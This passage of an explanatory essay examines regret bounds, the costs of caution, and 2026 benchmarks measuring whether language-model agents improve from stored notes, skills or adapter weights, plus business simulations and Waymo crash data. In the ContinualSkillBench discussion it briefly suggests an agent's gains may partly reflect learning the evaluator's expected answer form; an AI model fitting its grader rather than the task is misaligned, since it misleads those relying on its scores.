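This controller can have linear regret. Suppose a is 1, and a single disturbance moves x to 1/6. With no correction, x stays at 1/6. Disturbances could explain this for any a between −5 and 7, so the controller learns nothing. Its midpoint estimate of a stays at 0, so it never makes a correction. A controller that knew a would remove the deviation at the next step. If each step's loss is the size of the deviation, the regret after a million steps is about 167,000.

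The controller can also add test inputs at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, each larger than the last. Each test improves the estimate of a, and the controller soon cancels the deviation the test caused. Ho proved that if the tests grow roughly as √t, where t is the step number, regret grows only as √T. But both the tests and the largest deviation grow without limit.

Suppose the machine gains 1 per step minus the size of its deviation, and breaks if the deviation exceeds 100. In the example with a = 1, the controller with linear regret gains 5/6 per step forever. If each test at step t has size exactly √t, the controller with sublinear regret breaks the machine by step 16,384, when the test size is 128. Its regret bound counts that deviation as a loss of about 128 and assumes that the machine keeps running.

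Ho's exact result covers only the case where x is a single number, disturbances do as much harm as possible, and corrections carry no penalty. Ho doesn't claim that experiments are always a mistake. Even the policy with the best worst case may include them when the aim is a low total loss rather than a low peak.

Regret can still provide some evidence of safety if it counts every loss in full and no step can have negative regret, as in Liaw and Plaut's model. If the expected regret of a run is at most 1,000, the chance of a single loss of a million or more is at most 1 in 1,000. This guarantee weakens as regret accumulates. If expected regret grows as √T, it reaches a million after a trillion steps, and the same calculation no longer limits the chance of losing a million in one step. Sublinear growth is therefore not evidence of safety without the size of the regret bound, the length of the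 run and the size of a fatal loss.

### The price of caution

An agent that always abstains never loses anything, but its total stays at zero. Suppose 60 percent of situations are familiar and committing in them always gains 1. In the other 40 percent, committing gains 1 three times out of four and otherwise loses 9. An agent that always commits averages zero per step. One that abstains in every unfamiliar situation averages 0.6, and one that can tell the safe unfamiliar situations from the harmful ones averages 0.9.

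If the cautious agent could learn the difference at a one-time loss of 1,000, the extra 0.3 per step would make up for that loss in about 3,300 steps. A long-lived agent therefore has a strong reason to experiment when its losses are limited.

If the experiment could instead destroy the agent, running it would risk all the agent's future gains of 0.6 per step for a chance to earn 0.9 per step. Over a long run, taking this risk gives a higher expected total as long as the chance of destruction is below one third. Someone with only one agent may reasonably refuse a much smaller risk.

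Holding back isn't always safe. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where postponing action avoids irreversible spending but may allow irreversible warming. In Ho's system, doing nothing can be the most dangerous choice. If a is 5, an uncorrected deviation of 1 grows to 5, 25 and 125 over the next three steps, even without further disturbances.

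## What AI agents gain from experience in tests and deployment

Mathematicians can work out the long-run behaviour of the algorithms behind the guarantees on regret and survival because those algorithms follow exact rules. Agents built on language models don't, so researchers have to measure whether they gain from experience. In 2026, several groups gave these agents series of tasks and checked whether they did better with experience from earlier tasks than without it.

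### Where an agent keeps a lesson

A language model's answers depend on its context and on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Makers usually leave the weights alone once a model is in use, so the model itself learns nothing from a day's work. An agent can still carry a lesson to its next task in three ways:

- **Notes in memory.** The agent keeps a record or summary of earlier tasks and reads it before the next one. A stock-ordering agent might note that one supplier is closed on Fridays.
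- **Stored skills.** The agent saves a procedure, such as a checklist or a short program, and reuses it when a similar task comes up.
- **Changed weights.** Further training alters the model, so that it behaves differently without reading anything.

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) compares storing what an agent learns as written notes and skills with storing it in the model's weights. People can read notes and skills and pass them on to a different model, but they take up limited space in the context, and the agent has to find the right one at the right time. Changed weights take up no space in the context, but they require training hardware, and a change made for one model doesn't work in another.

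An agent can also improve because its makers correct it, for example by releasing a better model or rewriting a faulty note. The operator benefits either way. However, this improvement continues only as long as people keep finding and fixing faults, so it is weak evidence that the agent would keep improving by itself.

### Experienced agents against fresh ones

A rising score doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because the later tasks may be easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each agent on the same tasks under two conditions. In one, it kept its experience from earlier tasks, and in the other, it started every task afresh. The difference in reward is the *gain* from experience. Added up over all tasks, it equals the agent's regret against a copy of itself without memory, with the sign reversed. To compare different kinds of task,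 they divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (experienced average − fresh average) / (maximum − fresh average)

If a fresh agent averages 0.4 out of 1 and an experienced one averages 0.55, the normalised gain is 0.15/0.6, or 25 percent.

The benchmark has six series of problems, each with a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by working on it. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews that has cryptic column names and lists some prices in cents and others in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database changes, which makes some of the agent's knowledge wrong.

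All 12 combinations of model and memory system improved with experience, gaining between 6.2 and 25.4 percent of the room for improvement. The best combination was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the simplest method, keeping the whole history in the context. A system that maintains a playbook of lessons was the most expensive to run and gained only 8.6 percent. But a system that retrieves the ten most relevant memories did as well as the full history when both used GPT-5.4, so a separate memory isn't always worse.

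The best agent's gain kept growing in some series but not in others. In sales forecasting, its reward had risen by the third forecast and then held steady. In a radio-monitoring task, its advantage grew as it built a map of the channels in use. In poker, software engineering and a set of medical studies, experience made almost no difference.

A learning agent's total gain keeps growing even if its advantage on each task stays the same. The total levels off only if the advantage shrinks quickly enough, for instance because the database keeps changing and old notes become useless. Asawa and colleagues found signs of this problem when they tested GPT-5.4 with its full history. It gained almost nothing on the first problem after each change, so its overall gain came from adapting to each new version.

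*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used longer series, with 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law, finance and healthcare. After each task, the agent received the evaluator's feedback and could write or revise a skill. Agents scored higher when they worked through the series than when they started afresh in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field. The average improvement was about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

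The largest improvement was in healthcare, where GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 0.38 to 0.62. Much of the gain came from questions with one short correct answer, where its score rose from 32 to 86 percent. Part of what the agent learned may have been the form of answer the evaluator expected, which would be of little use with a different evaluator.

For two of the models and three of the fields, Guan and colleagues also tested agents that kept their history and feedback but wrote no skills. On average, these agents did as well as those that wrote skills. Stored skills helped with repeatable procedures and strict output formats, while the full history was often better for open-ended questions. GPT-4o, a weaker model, stored more skills but reused them less often. Because the tasks became harder over the course of the test, an average over all 100 tasks doesn't show whether the gain was still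 growing at the end.

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), agents worked through series of three to five related tasks, with 30 minutes per task to build a model that makes predictions from data. After a quarter of the time, experienced agents led fresh ones by an average of 24.0 points out of 100. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only the experienced Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent finished clearly ahead of its fresh counterpart, by 7.6 points.

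The early lead arose largely because experienced agents produced their first working solution sooner, and an agent without one scored zero. Sonnet 4.6 saved 8.6 minutes this way. The time saved hardly matters if only the result at the deadline counts, but if the agent can start its next task as soon as a solution is good enough, it saves time on every task and the total saving grows without limit.

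On artificial data, experienced agents tended to have a larger lead on later tasks than earlier ones. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that useful experience accumulates. But no series had more than five tasks, and most comparisons used a single pair of runs, so the results don't show how long the lead would keep growing.

The results also show that moving to a newer model raised scores more than experience did. Without experience, GPT-5.4 averaged 72.9 points and the newer GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 80.5, a gain of 7.6 points. Experience added only 0.2 points to GPT-5.4's final results.

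*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 professional jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. An agent receives the next assignment only after it passes the current one, which requires meeting every criterion, about 27 per assignment on average. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of assignments when it could revise each failed submission once. It completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 jobs (23.3 percent).

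The second figure is low mainly because a system must pass all five assignments to complete a job. A system with a 75 percent chance of passing each assignment would complete 24 percent of jobs. The best system passed the fifth assignment in 70 percent of the jobs where it got that far, compared with 66 percent for the second. Those jobs were probably easier, though, so the increase doesn't show that the system was learning.

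When agents received feedback and a second attempt, the share of assignments they passed rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points, a measure of correction within a task. The agents could also keep notes and skills across all 120 jobs, but the researchers have not yet compared them with agents whose memory is reset before each job, so the exam doesn't show how much experience from one job helped with the next.

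Most of these benchmarks use tasks chosen because they have something in common. *No Reset* (Froger and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents up to 20 ordinary tasks in one session and kept their history, files and other changes in place throughout. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, reports that agents became noticeably less reliable as old context and errors built up. Froger and colleagues taught a model to cope better with its own history by training it on sequences of tasks. On all three test sets, this worked better than training on the same tasks one at a time.

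How much an agent learns from a mistake also depends on what it is told afterwards. The halving algorithm needs only the right answer. *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a mathematical problem, told them the solution, and then tested them on the same problem with new inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94 percent of the new versions when the solution included an explanation and program code, but only 6 percent when it was just the answer. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 78 and 34 percent.

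### Wrong lessons and too many lessons

An agent that writes its own lessons can write false ones. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a false rule can return after someone deletes it. While the rule is in memory, the agent acts on it, and the records of those actions also go into memory. When the agent later searches its records for lessons, it may derive the same rule again.

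One remedy is for the agent to keep only records of what happened. When advice seems useful for a new task, the agent writes it from those records and discards it afterwards. A test of this remedy put three language models through ten rounds of learning each in three simulated settings: household chores, online shopping and science experiments. The table gives their success on new tasks, averaged over all nine combinations of model and setting.

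| What the agent keeps | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules only | 49.0% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary advice | 59.9% |

Every kind of memory helped on average, but agents did worse with both records and rules than with records alone. In one test, Llama-4-Scout succeeded in 54.7 percent of household tasks when it discarded its advice, 26.7 percent when it stored the advice for reuse, and 29.3 percent with no memory. With both records and rules, the model got worse in later rounds, most clearly in the science experiments.

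The evidence that false rules give rise to new ones is weaker. Wang and colleagues found a statistical association between earlier and later rules, but this could also arise if the same model keeps making the same misjudgement. If false rules do lead to new ones, they die out only if each produces fewer than one new false rule on average, as with repairs that introduce new faults.

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) reports on a memory system that IBM uses in its products. After each task, the model writes one to three short lessons, and the system merges similar ones into guidelines. One guideline drawn from many tasks was to keep requesting pages of results until a page held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the software returned 5 items per page, so it stopped after the first page and missed the rest.

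The IBM team rewrote this guideline by hand, and success on hard tasks rose from 66.7 to 73.0 percent. The system had relied on the guideline because it came from many tasks, but that shows only that the situation is common. Jayaram and colleagues advise against running such a memory unattended unless the system receives information about which lessons are correct or out of date.

They also found that the best amount of memory depends on the model. On 168 simulated tasks with everyday apps, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded in 79.8 percent without guidelines, 82.7 percent with 12, 85.7 percent with 47 and 89.3 percent with all 191. Three quarters of those guidelines came from a single lesson each, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from handling rare situations. The weaker gpt-oss-120b improved from 39.9 to 51.2 percent with all 199 of its guidelines, but to 55.4 percent with a selection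 of about 29. GLM-5 didn't improve.

Memory also adds to running costs, because the agent rereads its guidelines at every step. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the full set of guidelines raised the amount of text per task from 148,000 to 263,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Because the agent uses the extra tokens on every task, they add up to about 1.2 million for each additional success. Memory adds to net benefit only if an additional success is worth more than those tokens cost.

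Small measured gains from experience can be due to chance. Between identical runs of DeepSeek-V3.2, about 32 of the 168 tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse, although the total number of successes hardly changed. Some failures produce no visible error. In IBM's assistant CUGA, a fault prevented the agent from saving new memories, and a first evaluation found no clear benefit from memory. After the fault was fixed, one model's gain was small enough to be due to chance, while another model's score rose from 87.8 to 93.2 percent.

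### Lessons in the weights

Kansal and colleagues built a system called Self-Direction that turns failures into changed weights. When an agent fails a task, the system does the following:

1. The model reviews the failed attempt and writes up to 24 short examples of what to do instead.
2. The system uses these examples to train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights. The original weights stay the same.
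3. The agent tries again with the adapter switched on. If it fails, it makes one last attempt without it.
4. The system stores the adapter and can use it when the agent later fails a similar task.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. With Self-Direction, the share that Qwen3.6-27B solved rose from 51.7 to 65.5 percent. But the agent had up to three attempts at each task. Without any lessons, it solved 64.0 percent in at least one of three runs, so extra attempts could explain most of the increase.

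A test on 185 tasks that the agent had failed before, drawn from three benchmarks, gives better evidence that the lessons last. The agent faced each task three more times, with up to two attempts each time. With stored lessons, it succeeded all three times on 18.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 9.7 percent when it just tried again. The lessons therefore had a lasting effect, but on more than four fifths of the tasks the agent still failed at least one of the three times. On Terminal-Bench, the difference was one task out of 44.

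Some lessons carried over to new tasks. Adapters trained on easy research questions raised success on 86 harder ones from 40.7 to 51.2 percent, compared with 43 percent for a second attempt without lessons.

In Self-Direction, the agent always makes its first attempt with the unchanged model and uses a stored lesson only after a failure. This protects the agent's existing abilities, which a mismatched adapter would make worse than using no adapter. But the lesson can't prevent the first failure, which is a problem when that failure can't be undone. The agent, a grader or a user also has to notice the failure before the lesson is used.

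### A year in business

Most of these benchmarks count successes, but Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, measures cumulative reward in dollars. An agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. Epoch AI notes that even the top models earn only a small fraction of this. Such a model can still make a profit despite its large regret against the human strategy.

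Cheng and colleagues built a similar simulation in which they tracked profit every day, because a year-end balance doesn't show how the agent reached it. The agent sees the current state of the business and short summaries of up to eight recent steps. The table gives averages over five runs in a version without disruptions. The third column is cumulative profit, averaged over all 365 days.

| Model | Total profit at year's end | Total profit, averaged over the year | Earnings per day, first 90 days | Earnings per day, last 90 days |
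|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5,530 | $2,634 | $12.80 | $14.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2,643 | $1,237 | $5.69 | $7.67 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $1,972 | $1,192 | $5.89 | $2.86 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | $495 | −$10 | −$3.34 | $2.83 |

Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro made an average profit of $495 across five runs, but it spent much of the year at a loss. It kept trying to buy or stock products that didn't fit the machine's small slots. In three runs, it eventually switched to suitable products and recovered. In the other two, its total losses reached $500 and it went bankrupt. The three surviving businesses must therefore have made about $1,160 on average, so the overall average isn't typical of either group.

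In a harder version with refunds, fraud attempts and machine faults, Hy3 Preview earned an average of $1,555 but completed only one of its five runs. The simulator stopped the other four after 20 days without a successful order. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed all five runs, with average profits between $2,433 and $2,884.

### Driverless cars

An error by a driverless car can injure or kill someone, unlike a simulated bankruptcy. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports an analysis by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. The analysis found that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company's cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

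The comparison policy here is a human driver. The result is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers would, but it doesn't show that the cars are improving, because the analysis gives a single figure for the whole period. None of the sources on Waymo's record cited here shows the crash rate falling over time. Showing improvement would require separate rates for successive periods on similar roads, because adding freeways or new cities also changes the risk.

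Waymo's engineers, not the cars themselves, correct the cars' errors. When one car makes an error, they can change the software of every car, so even a crash that destroys one car can lead to improvements in the others. This can protect other people, though it doesn't help those hurt in the crash. Fixes also take time. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

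Shared software also means that one fault can affect the whole fleet. Fortune reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says that no collisions or injuries resulted, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Like an agent that abstains outside a trusted region, the fleet stayed off freeways but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

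### How far a finite test reaches

No finite record can prove that a total will grow without limit. Kimi K2.6's earnings in the one-year simulated business fell from $5.89 per day at the start to $2.86 at the end, and the simulation can't show whether they would have leveled off or kept falling. If they stayed at $2.86, the business would earn about $1,040 more every year, without limit. If they kept falling at the same relative rate, all its future earnings would add up to only about $970.

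A test can estimate an agent's average reward per task, which determines the long-run result if the tasks and the agent stay the same. If each success gains 1 and each failure loses 9, an agent breaks even at an error rate of 10 percent. The CUGA model whose success rate rose from 87.8 to 93.2 percent would then go from losing 0.22 per task to gaining 0.32. DeepSeek-V3.2, at 89.3 percent with all its guidelines, would still lose 0.07 per task. But with 168 test tasks, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, so it remains uncertain whether either model would gain or lose in the long run.

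The models in all these tests are also older than the leading models of December 2026. Operators often replace a model within months, so it is hard to observe how much an agent would gain over many years with the same model. If the agent's notes and skills pass to a new model, its performance record reflects both what it learned and how developers improved the model.

Finite tests are least informative about rare, irreversible losses. A model that completes all five simulated years could have a yearly failure rate of up to about 45 percent, because even at that rate it would complete all five about one time in 20. By the same standard, a type of accident that has not happened in 270 million miles could happen as often as once every 90 million miles.
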